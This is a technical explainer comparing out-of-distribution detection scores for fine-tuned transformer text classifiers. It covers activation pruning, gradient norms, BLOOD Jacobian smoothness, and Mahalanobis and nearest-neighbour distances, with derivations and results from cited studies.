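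The result also depends on the sign of each unit, which is arbitrary. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), we can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing any logit. Doing this to the third unit changes the activations to (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, −0.3). ASH-S now keeps 0.9 and 0.8, the factor is exp(1.5/1.7) = 2.42, and the result is (2.17, 0, 1.93, 0). The two classifiers return the same probabilities for every text, yet ASH-S can give them different scores. Fine-tuning starts from a head with random weights, so each unit's sign is largely a matter of chance.

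ReAct has the same weakness, because a cap of 0.9 lowers an activation of 0.95 but leaves −0.95 unchanged. It can also change activations only slightly. Tanh activations cannot exceed 1, so this cap lowers each one by at most 0.1.

Reversing a unit's sign does not affect DICE, because the product of weight and activation stays the same. However, DICE may drop the weights of a useful unit if its activations average to 0. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.9 for positive film reviews and −0.9 for negative ones separates the classes perfectly, but its average activation over a balanced training set is 0, and so are its average contributions. A ReLU unit with an activation of 0.9 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones would average 0.45 and could keep its weight for the positive class.

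The library's ELECTRA head probably uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17. Its activations would be closer to those of an image network, although several hundred slightly negative values could still make s1 negative. To check which function a head uses, one can compute the penultimate activations of a few hundred texts and find the minimum. A minimum near −1 suggests tanh, one near −0.17 suggests GELU, and one of exactly 0 suggests ReLU.

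Jelenić and colleagues applied ReAct with the 90th percentile and ASH-S with 90% pruning to RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ASH-S had a lower AUROC than plain energy in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, while ReAct's AUROC was always within 2.5 points of energy's. Signed activations would help explain both findings for RoBERTa, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation because ASH-S did equally badly on ELECTRA.

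### Gradients with the predicted class as label

In training, the optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to adjust each weight for a given example. A new text has no label, but we can treat the predicted class as correct, compute the gradient and use its norm, or length, as an OOD score. A trained network should need little adjustment to fit a familiar text, so a larger norm suggests that the text is OOD.

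For the output layer, this norm has a simple formula. Let h be the vector of penultimate activations and p the vector of class probabilities. Let y be a one-hot vector, with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The loss L is −log of the predicted class's probability, and its derivative with respect to the logit z_c is p_c − y_c. The weight w_ci affects only z_c, where it multiplies h_i, so

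∂L/∂w_ci = (p_c − y_c) h_i.

The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all these derivatives, and it splits into two factors:

Σ_c Σ_i (p_c − y_c)² h_i² = Σ_c (p_c − y_c)² × Σ_i h_i².

Taking the square root gives

gradient norm = ‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖.

This needs only the probabilities and the activations, not a backward pass. Including the bias terms replaces ‖h‖ with √(‖h‖² + 1), which makes almost no difference when h has 768 components of ordinary size.

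The first factor, the norm of p − y, gives nearly the same information as the MSP, written m here. With two classes, the entries of p − y are 1 − m and −(1 − m), so the norm is √2 (1 − m). With more classes, the norm lies between 1 − m and √2 (1 − m), depending on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a 1 − m of 0.064 and a norm of 0.081.

The gradient score can rank two texts differently from MSP only if differences in their activation norms, or in how the remaining probability is split among the other classes, outweigh the difference in 1 − m, which is often large. For example, MSPs of 0.9 and 0.999 give 1 − m values of 0.1 and 0.001, so on a two-class task the second text would need an activation norm more than 100 times as large as the first's to reverse the ranking. This doesn't happen in practice with a tanh head, because the norm cannot exceed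 √768, or 27.7, and many activations are usually far from 0. The two scores mainly disagree on the order of texts with similar MSPs.

Taking gradients in other layers does not remove the dependence on MSP. With two classes and any set of weights,

gradient norm = (1 − m) · ‖∇g‖,

where ∇g is the gradient of the gap g between the two logits. The second factor can vary more for deeper layers, but the first remains. The sentiment classifier that gives the patent abstract a probability of 0.98 therefore multiplies its gradient by 0.02, just as it would for a film review with the same probability.

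This general formula helps when a gradient score is described vaguely. Jelenić and colleagues describe theirs as the L2 norm of the penultimate layer's gradient, which could refer to more than one set of derivatives. It cannot be the gradient with respect to the penultimate activations. On a two-class task such as SST-2, that gradient's norm is (1 − m) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖. The second factor is the same for every text, so the score would have the same AUROC as MSP, but the AUROCs they report for the two on SST-2 differ slightly, by 0.07 points for RoBERTa. The gradient score was within one point of MSP in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

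### GradNorm and the uniform target

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, propose a gradient score called GradNorm that has the opposite sign. In place of a one-hot label, they use a uniform target, which gives every class a probability of 1/C. The derivative with respect to a logit becomes p_c − 1/C. They also use the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, for which the same factorisation holds:

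GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ |p_c − 1/C|.

A confident prediction is far from uniform, so making it uniform would take a large adjustment. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a *large* norm as a sign of ID input, so the OOD score is the negative of GradNorm.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments with an ImageNet classifier, ID photos had larger gradients than OOD photos with the uniform target, but smaller gradients with a one-hot label for the predicted class. The smaller gradients are expected because training minimises the one-hot loss on ID data. The two groups overlapped much more with the one-hot label. Huang and colleagues also found that gradients from the last layer alone worked better than gradients from the whole network, and that the L1 norm worked better than higher-order norms.

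With two classes, the second factor of GradNorm is 2m − 1. For a confident classifier, this is close to 1 for most texts, so the activation norm mostly determines the ranking. Suppose text A has an MSP of 0.999 and ‖h‖₁ = 500, while text B has an MSP of 0.95 and ‖h‖₁ = 560. GradNorm is 499 for A and 504 for B, so B looks slightly more in-distribution. The gradient score with the predicted class as label puts them in the opposite order, because 1 − m is 50 times as large for B. On a confident two-class classifier, this score ranks texts mostly by MSP.

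This makes GradNorm more promising as an addition to MSP, provided that activation size separates ID from OOD text. In a ReLU network, a unit returns a high value when its feature is present, so large activations are a plausible sign of a familiar photo. In a tanh head, ‖h‖₁ measures how close the activations are to −1 or 1. Fine-tuning may push them toward these values for ID texts, but nothing in the loss prevents the same from happening for OOD texts.

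Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, question whether the gradient contributes anything. They note that an earlier method by Lee and AlRegib also uses a uniform target but treats a large gradient as a sign of *novelty*, reasoning that a network needs a large change to learn something new. The two methods do much the same calculation but rest on contradictory intuitions about what a large gradient means.

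Igoe and colleagues then compared seven gradient scores with scores that use only the class probabilities. They used each of three small image datasets in turn as ID and the other two as OOD. GradNorm on the last layer had a mean AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.935 for its probability factor alone. Their own gradient score, ExGrad, averages the gradient norm over all possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It reached 0.926, compared with 0.933 for its probability factor alone. The AUROCs varied by about 0.05 to 0.09 between pairs of datasets, so these gaps do not show that the simpler scores are better, but they give little reason to compute gradients.

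Igoe and colleagues conclude that such scores depend on the size of the activations and the predicted probabilities, which can be computed without derivatives. They acknowledge that Huang and colleagues got better results from the product of the two factors than from either alone. Those results came from a classifier with 1,000 classes, whereas the small datasets have ten. On a two-class text task, the probability factors of GradNorm and ExGrad both rank texts exactly as MSP does, so any difference from MSP must come from ‖h‖₁.

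### A gradient norm derived from parameter uncertainty

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) gives a different reason for using gradients. Many settings of a network's weights would fit the training data about equally well. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input when the prediction differs a lot between these settings. The paper's method approximates this disagreement without an ensemble, using one forward and one backward pass through a single model.

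Let P(θ) be the probability that the model with weights θ gives to its prediction, and let θ* be the trained weights. For weights close to θ*,

P(θ) ≈ P(θ*) + G · (θ − θ*),

where G is the gradient of P at θ*. The variance of P is then approximately GᵀΣG, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the plausible weights. This matrix is far too large to compute for a language model. They assume that it is isotropic, meaning that all weights vary independently and by the same amount. The variance is then proportional to ‖G‖², the squared gradient norm. For aleatoric uncertainty, they use P(1 − P).

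The isotropic assumption is crude, but the usual alternative requires an estimate of Σ. Without the training data, that estimate has to come from other text and depends on which text is chosen. To show this, Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, on 20 Newsgroups and estimated the covariance separately from four groups of topics. Relative to the full-data estimate, each of the four gave its lowest uncertainty on its own topics. The isotropic version preserved the full-data ranking better than any of them, with a rank correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962.

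They also compared the squared norm with reference estimates from sampling many sets of weights, which is possible only for small networks on artificial problems. For classification, the rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

Grünefeld and colleagues had mixed results when they tested how well each score separated correct from incorrect answers on four large language models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined epistemic and aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for asking the model whether its answer was true. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, asking the model reached 0.69, the combined estimate 0.61 and the gradient term alone 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that parameter uncertainty is useful when a question has several plausible, conflicting answers, and less useful when a model has memorised a wrong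 fact.

None of these results measures OOD detection. The researchers deliberately avoid it as a test because epistemic uncertainty depends on which weights are plausible, so an input's distance from the training data does not determine it by itself. For example, a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, even when the input is unfamiliar.

The two-class case makes the limitation concrete. The gradient of the probability m is m(1 − m)∇g, so

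‖G‖² = m²(1 − m)² · ‖∇g‖².

The epistemic estimate contains the square of the aleatoric estimate m(1 − m) as a factor. If the classifier is highly confident about the patent abstract, this factor is tiny, and only an extremely large ‖∇g‖² could give the abstract a high epistemic estimate.

The table compares the gradient scores for two classes, using only the gradients for the output weights. Grünefeld and colleagues use gradients for all the weights, so the last row is a restricted version of their score.

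| Score | Two-class formula | A larger value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class as label | √2 (1 − m) ‖h‖ | OOD |
| GradNorm | (2m − 1) ‖h‖₁ | ID |
| ExGrad | 4m(1 − m) ‖h‖₁ | OOD |
| Squared gradient norm of the probability | 2m²(1 − m)² ‖h‖² | OOD |

If ID texts have larger activations, as Huang and colleagues found for photos, the activation norm strengthens GradNorm but partly cancels the probability factor in ExGrad. The same applies to the other two rows.

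### BLOOD: how sharply a layer responds

BLOOD scores a text by how smoothly its representations change from layer to layer, rather than by the predicted probabilities. Jelenić and colleagues hypothesise that training makes these changes smooth for ID text, because the network learns a natural progression between levels of abstraction. They hypothesise that this progression does not fit OOD text, so the representations of OOD text should change less smoothly. They expect the difference to be largest in the upper, task-specific layers.

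"Smooth" has a precise meaning here. Suppose h is a text's representation at one layer and f(h) its representation at the next. If we shift h slightly and f(h) hardly moves, the transformation is smooth at that point. The Jacobian J collects all the partial derivatives, with J_ij = ∂f_i/∂h_j, and BLOOD uses its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries:

φ = ‖J‖²_F = Σ_i Σ_j J_ij².

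If we add independent random noise with a small variance ε² to every component of h, the expected squared change in the output is about ε²φ. A higher φ therefore means that the output is more sensitive to changes in h and, by the hypothesis, that the text is more likely to be OOD. Jelenić and colleagues compute φ for the vector of the marker at the start of the text, so each Jacobian between two transformer layers has 768 × 768 (589,824) entries.

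Smoothness is often defined by the spectral norm, which measures the response only in the most sensitive direction. The paper uses the Frobenius norm because it is easier to estimate, and notes that all matrix norms are equivalent. Equivalent norms stay within a constant factor of each other, but they can still rank texts differently. A Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and φ is the sum of their squares. A Jacobian with a single non-zero singular value of 3 has φ = 9, while one with 100 singular values of 0.5 has φ = 25. BLOOD therefore ranks the second as more OOD, although its response in the most sensitive direction is only one sixth as large.

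### Estimating the norm with random vectors

Automatic differentiation can compute the product Jv for any vector v without building the Jacobian J. Computing all of J this way would take 768 products, one for each column. Jelenić and colleagues avoid this by drawing two random vectors, v and w, whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They then compute (wᵀJv)², whose expected value is φ.

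The proof takes three steps. First, write out the product:

wᵀJv = Σ_i Σ_j w_i J_ij v_j.

Squaring it gives a sum over pairs of terms:

(wᵀJv)² = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k Σ_l w_i w_k v_j v_l J_ij J_kl.

Since v and w are independent, the expectation of w_i w_k v_j v_l is E[w_i w_k] · E[v_j v_l]. The first factor is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if j = l and 0 otherwise. Only the terms with i = k and j = l remain in the expectation, and they add up to Σ J_ij² = φ.

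A small example confirms this. Let J have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), so that φ = 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. Let every component of v and w be 1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives mean 0 and variance 1. There are 16 combinations of v and w, but reversing all the signs of either vector leaves the square unchanged, so four cases are enough:

| v | Jv | w | wᵀJv | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 16 |
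| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 24/4 = 6, as it should be. But a single pair of vectors can give anything from 0 to 16, so Jelenić and colleagues average over 50 pairs for each layer, drawing the vectors' components from a normal distribution.

The estimate is still noisy with 50 pairs. For normal vectors, the variance of one square is 2φ² + 6Σσ⁴, where the σ are the singular values of J. Σσ⁴ equals φ² if one direction dominates and is much smaller if many directions contribute equally. The standard deviation of one square therefore lies between about 1.4φ and 2.8φ, and averaging over 50 pairs reduces it to between 0.2φ and 0.4φ. Two texts whose true values differ by 10% will often be ranked in the wrong order. A text's score also changes from run to run unless the random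 seed is fixed.

The paper's appendix describes a more precise estimator, the squared length of Jv, which also has the expected value φ. In the example, it gives 10 for v = (1, 1) and 2 for v = (1, −1), which again average 6. Averaged over 50 normally distributed vectors, its standard deviation is at most 0.2φ, and far less if many directions contribute. Jelenić and colleagues recommend it whenever Jv is quick to compute. They use forward-mode differentiation, which produces Jv anyway, so projecting it onto w only adds noise.

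The paper tests two versions of the score. BLOOD_M is the mean of φ over all transformations between layers, and BLOOD_L is φ for the last transformation alone. A plain mean gives the most influence to the layers with the largest norms, whether or not they separate ID from OOD text. If some OOD texts are available, logistic regression can learn a weight for each layer. Jelenić and colleagues fitted it on 5% of their ID and OOD test texts, which improved detection in most cases but made BLOOD an open-box method.

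Anyone implementing BLOOD_L should check which map the paper means by the "last transformation". In the paper's notation, layer L is the map to the logits, so the formula for BLOOD_L seems to use that map, but the description of the experiments refers to the marker's representations between layers. If the head is a single linear layer, the Jacobian of the map to the logits is just the layer's weight matrix, which is the same for every text, so the scores would differ between texts only because of estimation noise.

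### Evidence that fine-tuning smooths the ID region

If fine-tuning produces the smoothness, the gap between ID and OOD scores should be largest in the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Jelenić and colleagues broadly found this when they compared each layer's BLOOD scores before and after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. In ELECTRA, the last layer changed most, and the final transformation became much smoother for ID texts.

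They also expected fine-tuning to move the representations of ID texts further than those of OOD texts. For each text, they measured the Euclidean distance between its representations before and after fine-tuning. They calculated the probability that a random ID text's representation had moved further than a random OOD text's, so 50% means no difference. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus for training language models. The table gives this probability in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

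| Task (number of classes) | RoBERTa, mean of layers | RoBERTa, last layer | ELECTRA, mean of layers | ELECTRA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film-review sentiment (2) | 67 | 64 | 82 | 79 |
| Subjective or objective text (2) | 79 | 68 | 77 | 76 |
| AG News topics (4) | 73 | 60 | 81 | 81 |
| TREC question types (6) | 91 | 74 | 100 | 99 |
| BigPatent categories (9) | 56 | 40 | 93 | 83 |
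| Amazon product categories (12) | 53 | 34 | 82 | 82 |
| Film genres (15) | 34 | 46 | 84 | 84 |
| 20 Newsgroups topics (20) | 41 | 50 | 79 | 80 |

ELECTRA fits the expectation on every task. RoBERTa fits it on the first four but not on the last four, where OOD texts often moved as far as ID texts or further. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points for the mean of layers on BigPatent.

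Jelenić and colleagues propose a second mechanism for these four tasks, which they call the more complex ones. They suggest that RoBERTa has to change more to learn them, and that these changes make the transformations smoother in the ID region but, as a side effect, sharper elsewhere. OOD texts would still have higher BLOOD scores. The scores before and after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews do show this sharpening in RoBERTa.

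The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing results that contradicted their first expectation. Their complexity measure estimates how much information is needed to describe a task's labels given its texts. It doesn't match the split perfectly, because it rates SST-2 as more complex than the Amazon task. The number of classes fits better, since RoBERTa's results change between six and nine classes.

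To test the role of complexity, they kept only two classes in each of the patent, Amazon and film-genre tasks and fine-tuned the models again. In RoBERTa, the mean probability that ID texts moved further rose from between 34% and 56% to between 87% and 95%. BLOOD_L's AUROC fell in five of the six combinations of model and task, as expected if the simpler tasks no longer sharpened the OOD region. But the size of the rise in probability did not match the size of the fall in AUROC. On the patent task, the probability rose by 39 points in RoBERTa and only 4 in ELECTRA, while AUROC fell by 10 points in RoBERTa and 25 in ELECTRA. Removing classes also cut the training sets to between about a third and three fifths of their original size, so task complexity was not the only change.

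How far a representation moves is only indirect evidence about smoothness, because fine-tuning could shift a whole region by the same amount without making any transformation smoother or sharper. The BLOOD scores from before and after fine-tuning test the hypothesis more directly because they measure smoothness.

Tests on image networks suggest that the last-layer version, BLOOD_L, depends on how the network was trained. It worked well on a pretrained vision transformer after fine-tuning, but its AUROC never exceeded 51% on convolutional networks trained from scratch. Jelenić and colleagues attribute this to such networks doing more of their learning in the lower layers. Six of the eight AUROCs on convolutional networks were within a point of 50%, which a linear last layer would also produce because its Jacobian is constant. The other two were 14% and 24%, which a constant Jacobian can't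 explain.

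## Computing scores by distance from the training data

The sentiment classifier can give the patent abstract a probability of 0.98 even if the abstract's representation is unlike that of any film review. Distance scores measure this difference directly. Like energy, they take one pass through the model at test time, but they compare the resulting vector with statistics stored from ID texts. This makes them open-box methods.

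### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean takes into account how much ID texts vary in each direction:

1. Run labelled ID texts through the model and store a vector h for each.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new text, compute d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class.
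5. Use the smallest d_c as the OOD score.

d_c is a squared distance, which doesn't change the ranking. All classes share one covariance matrix because a class with a few hundred texts has too few to determine its own 768 × 768 matrix.

Suppose the vectors have only two components, which vary independently with variances 1 and 0.01. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector that deviates from the class mean by (a, b) is then a² + 100b². A one-unit deviation is one standard deviation in the first component but ten in the second, so its squared distance is 1 or 100 respectively. If a film review deviates by (2, 0) and the patent abstract by (0, 0.5), the review scores as more out-of-distribution by Euclidean distance, but the abstract does by Mahalanobis distance, with a squared distance of 25 compared with the review's 4.

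One unusual value stands out less when the vectors have 768 components. If Σ is invertible, the squared distance from a text to its own class mean averages exactly 768 over the texts used to compute Σ, or 1 per direction. If the vectors are also normally distributed, these squared distances have a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), about 39. An extra 100 from one direction therefore puts a text only about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

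### Why the distance suits fine-tuned transformers

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the method on requests to dialogue systems. Each class is an intent, such as asking for the weather, and the OOD requests fit none of the known intents. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for RoBERTa and for a convolutional network (CNN) with pretrained word vectors.

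| Dataset | Intents | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| SNIPS | 7, some held out as OOD | 95.3 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 87.1 |

The distance improved on MSP every time with RoBERTa, but on SNIPS it made the CNN worse. To explain why it works so well with transformers, Podolskiy and colleagues rewrite the formula using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the ID vectors vary along them:

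d_c = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i,

where y_i is the text's deviation from the class mean along component i and λ_i is the ID variance along it. The two-dimensional example has this form, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01.

Fine-tuning clusters ID texts tightly around their class means. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between a CLINC150 request and its class mean was 0.96, and the means of different classes were nearly orthogonal. The 150 means span at most 150 directions, far fewer than the vectors have. ID texts hardly vary outside those directions, so the λ_i there are tiny and even a small deviation adds a lot to the distance. Podolskiy and colleagues plotted the individual terms of the distance for the CLINC150 test texts and found that OOD requests had much larger terms beyond the 150th component. Neither the CNN nor RoBERTa before fine-tuning showed this pattern. Euclidean distance,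 which weights every direction equally, did far worse than Mahalanobis distance.

This explanation assumes that OOD texts fall outside the directions that ID texts occupy, but some don't. The detector accepted a request to read out a friend's text message because the request was close to the intent for sending one. The researchers also warn that overfitting the classifier may spoil the geometry the score relies on.

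A marginal version measures the distance to a single mean of all in-distribution texts and needs no labels. It gave similar results to the class-by-class version and held up better with less training data.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, address OOD inputs that resemble the training data closely. Their relative Mahalanobis distance takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the marginal distance:

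relative score = min d_c − d₀,

where d₀ uses the mean and covariance of all ID vectors together, ignoring the labels. The subtraction is meant to remove deviations that have nothing to do with the classes.

Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The variance around the overall mean (0, 0) is then 1 + 9 = 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

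| Text's vector | min d_c | d₀ | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), unusual in the second direction | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The ordinary distance ranks the vector (3, 4) as the most out-of-distribution of the three. Its relative score is the same as that of a text at the class mean, because the deviation of 4 adds 16 to both distances, and the two 16s cancel in the subtraction.

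The same cancellation happens in 768 dimensions. The two covariance matrices differ only through the separation of the class means, which involves at most C − 1 directions. For two equally common classes, the whole score depends on one number, t = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), where μ is the overall mean:

relative score = D²/4 − |t| + t²/(4 + D²).

D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, or 36 in the example. The sign of t shows which class is nearer, so t works much like the gap between two logits. On SST-2, the relative distance therefore loses nearly everything that distinguishes the Mahalanobis distance from a score based on the classifier's outputs. The patent abstract gets the same score as a typical positive review if the two have the same t.

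With 150 intents, 149 directions remain, so the loss is much smaller. Ren and colleagues report that relative distance improved detection on image, intent and genomic benchmarks, by up to 15% AUROC on the genomic one. These results do not carry over to two-class sentiment tasks, where the marginal distance that the method subtracts may contain most of the useful signal.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

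The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms one cluster and that all clusters have roughly the same shape. If the negative reviews form two separate clusters, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and a text there gets a distance near 0. A k-nearest-neighbour score avoids this by comparing the text with individual training texts:

1. Scale every ID vector to length 1 and store it.
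2. Scale the new text's vector to length 1.
3. Find its k-th closest stored vector and use the distance to it as the OOD score.

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. With k = 1, the score therefore ranks texts in the same order as the negative of their highest cosine similarity to any training text. Scaling discards each vector's original length, so a text whose vector is unusually long or short still gets an ordinary score if its direction is close to that of a training vector.

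Nearest neighbours also need more storage than the Mahalanobis distance. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, and their 768-number vectors take up about 207 megabytes in 32-bit precision. The means and covariance for the Mahalanobis distance take up 2.4 megabytes, however many training texts there are.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a distance with the energy score. Like ReAct and DICE, it began with image classifiers.

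1. Shift the penultimate activations so that the output layer's biases disappear.
2. Find the principal directions of the training texts' activations and keep the leading ones. For any text, let r be the length of the part of its vector that lies outside them.
3. Divide the average maximum logit of the training texts by their average r to get a constant α.
4. For a new text, add αr to the list of logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and apply the softmax. The probability of this virtual class is the OOD score.

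For the logits (4, 1, 0), whose exponentials add up to 58.32, a virtual logit of 1 gives a score of 0.04 and a virtual logit of 5 gives 0.72. The score ranks texts in the same order as αr + E(x), where E(x) is the energy. The first term, αr, follows Podolskiy and colleagues' account that OOD texts leave the directions ID texts occupy, but it weights all the outside directions equally and never divides by a tiny variance. The second term, E(x), adds a weakness, because energy depends on the average logit, which training does not fix. Baran and colleagues include ViM and nearest neighbours in their benchmark of text classifiers.

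### Training the classifier to form tighter classes

If distance works because ID texts cluster tightly, training that tightens the clusters should help. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with an extra contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They compared two versions:

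- The supervised contrastive loss raises the cosine similarity of texts from the same class relative to that of other pairs. Its gradient becomes very small once the classes are clearly separated.
- The margin loss minimises the squared distance between texts of the same class, and penalises any pair from different classes that is closer than a margin. The margin is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the current batch.

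They trained with five random seeds on each of four datasets: SST-2, IMDb, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a set of questions in six types. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks. The table gives the averages over the four training sets. FAR95 here is the share of OOD texts accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID texts.

| Score | No extra loss, AUROC / FAR95 | Supervised contrastive | Margin |
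|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1 / 35.0 | 90.4 / 46.3 | 93.0 / 33.7 |
| Energy | 94.0 / 34.7 | 90.5 / 43.5 | 93.9 / 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 / 7.3 | 98.3 / 10.5 | 99.5 / 1.7 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 98.2 / 9.7 | 97.7 / 13.0 | 99.0 / 3.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of score. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier fine-tuned in the ordinary way raises the AUROC by 4.4 points, and the margin loss adds another point. The supervised contrastive loss lowers the average AUROC of all four scores. Classification accuracy stays within half a point in every case.

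The advantage nearly disappears when the OOD texts come from the same dataset as the training texts. Zhou and colleagues held out one class at random, trained on the others, and tried to detect texts from the held-out class. On 20 Newsgroups, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.4%, the Mahalanobis distance 77.2%, and the margin loss with the Mahalanobis distance 78.5%. No combination exceeded 80% on either of the two datasets tested.

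The researchers computed the means and covariance from the validation set, which for SST-2 has only 872 sentences, while RoBERTa-large produces vectors of 1,024 numbers. After subtracting two class means, 872 vectors can vary in at most 870 directions, so Σ has no inverse. The researchers used a pseudo-inverse instead, which ignores directions with zero observed variance. In the two-dimensional example, a deviation of 1 contributes 100 if the variance is 0.01 but nothing if it is 0. On SST-2, the pseudo-inverse ignores at least 154 directions, where a deviation would be especially informative. Anyone copying this set-up could avoid the problem by using the 67,349 training sentences.

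Their printed formula puts a minus sign in front of the Mahalanobis distance, although they define higher scores as more likely OOD. Implementing the formula literally would turn an AUROC of 98% into 2%.

### Is fine-tuning needed?

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning consistently improves detection. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, and in the full title they call pretrained language models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection. They ran in-distribution (ID) texts through RoBERTa-base without fine-tuning it, stored the first-token vectors, and used them to compute Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. They compared the results with those from RoBERTa-base after up to ten epochs of fine-tuning.

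The table shows AUROC in per cent for three of the nine dataset pairs, using the Mahalanobis distance and ordinary cross-entropy training. NewsCategory contains HuffPost news items, and its OOD texts come from sections left out of training.

| ID and OOD texts | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, 1 epoch | AUROC, 10 epochs | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Accuracy, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE sentence pairs | 100.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
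| IMDb, SST-2 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| NewsCategory, new sections | 55.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 74.5 | 89.0 |

Fine-tuning lowers the AUROC in the first two rows and raises it greatly in the third. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the texts cluster. The pretrained model puts each source in a separate cluster, so texts from another source lie far away, but texts from the same source overlap whatever their topic. Fine-tuning splits that single cluster by class. On NewsCategory, the average angle between the class means rose from 3° to 89° after one epoch. Texts on new topics can then lie apart from the known classes, but texts from other sources end up between the class clusters.

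The nearest-neighbour score did better than the Mahalanobis distance on the third pair, with 81.6% for the pretrained model and 92.4% after ten epochs. A representation can therefore hold useful information even when one distance score performs poorly.

The "near perfect" results cover a narrow set of shifts. Seven of the eight pairs with different sources use 20 Newsgroups as ID text, and most of their OOD sets contain much shorter texts, such as image captions, single review sentences and one-line requests. Among those seven, the pretrained model's lowest AUROC was 99.0%, on IMDb, whose reviews are long like the newsgroup posts. The eighth pair is IMDb and SST-2. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports average lengths of 230 tokens for IMDb and 19 for SST-2. A detector that only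 counted tokens might do very well on pairs with such large differences in length.

Chen and colleagues tested more kinds of shift, again with RoBERTa-base and five seeds. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDb, and toxic tweets with toxic Wikipedia comments, using each dataset in turn as ID. For semantic shift, they held out classes from two news datasets and two intent datasets. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent.

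| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned model | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned model | 72.6 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with the margin loss | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained model | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained model | 92.7 | 78.7 |

This pattern reconciles the earlier findings. Podolskiy and colleagues used intent datasets, which test mainly semantic shift, where fine-tuning helps, while Uppaal and colleagues got their striking results when the source of the text changed.

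The pretrained model is not always near perfect, though, even for a change of source. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID texts, the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained RoBERTa accepted 0.01% of the OOD texts with SST-2 as ID, 1.5% with IMDb, 44% with tweets and 74% with Wikipedia comments. The average over these four background shifts also varied by model, from 30% for RoBERTa-base to 59% for RoBERTa-large and 61% for BERT. None of these experiments included ELECTRA.

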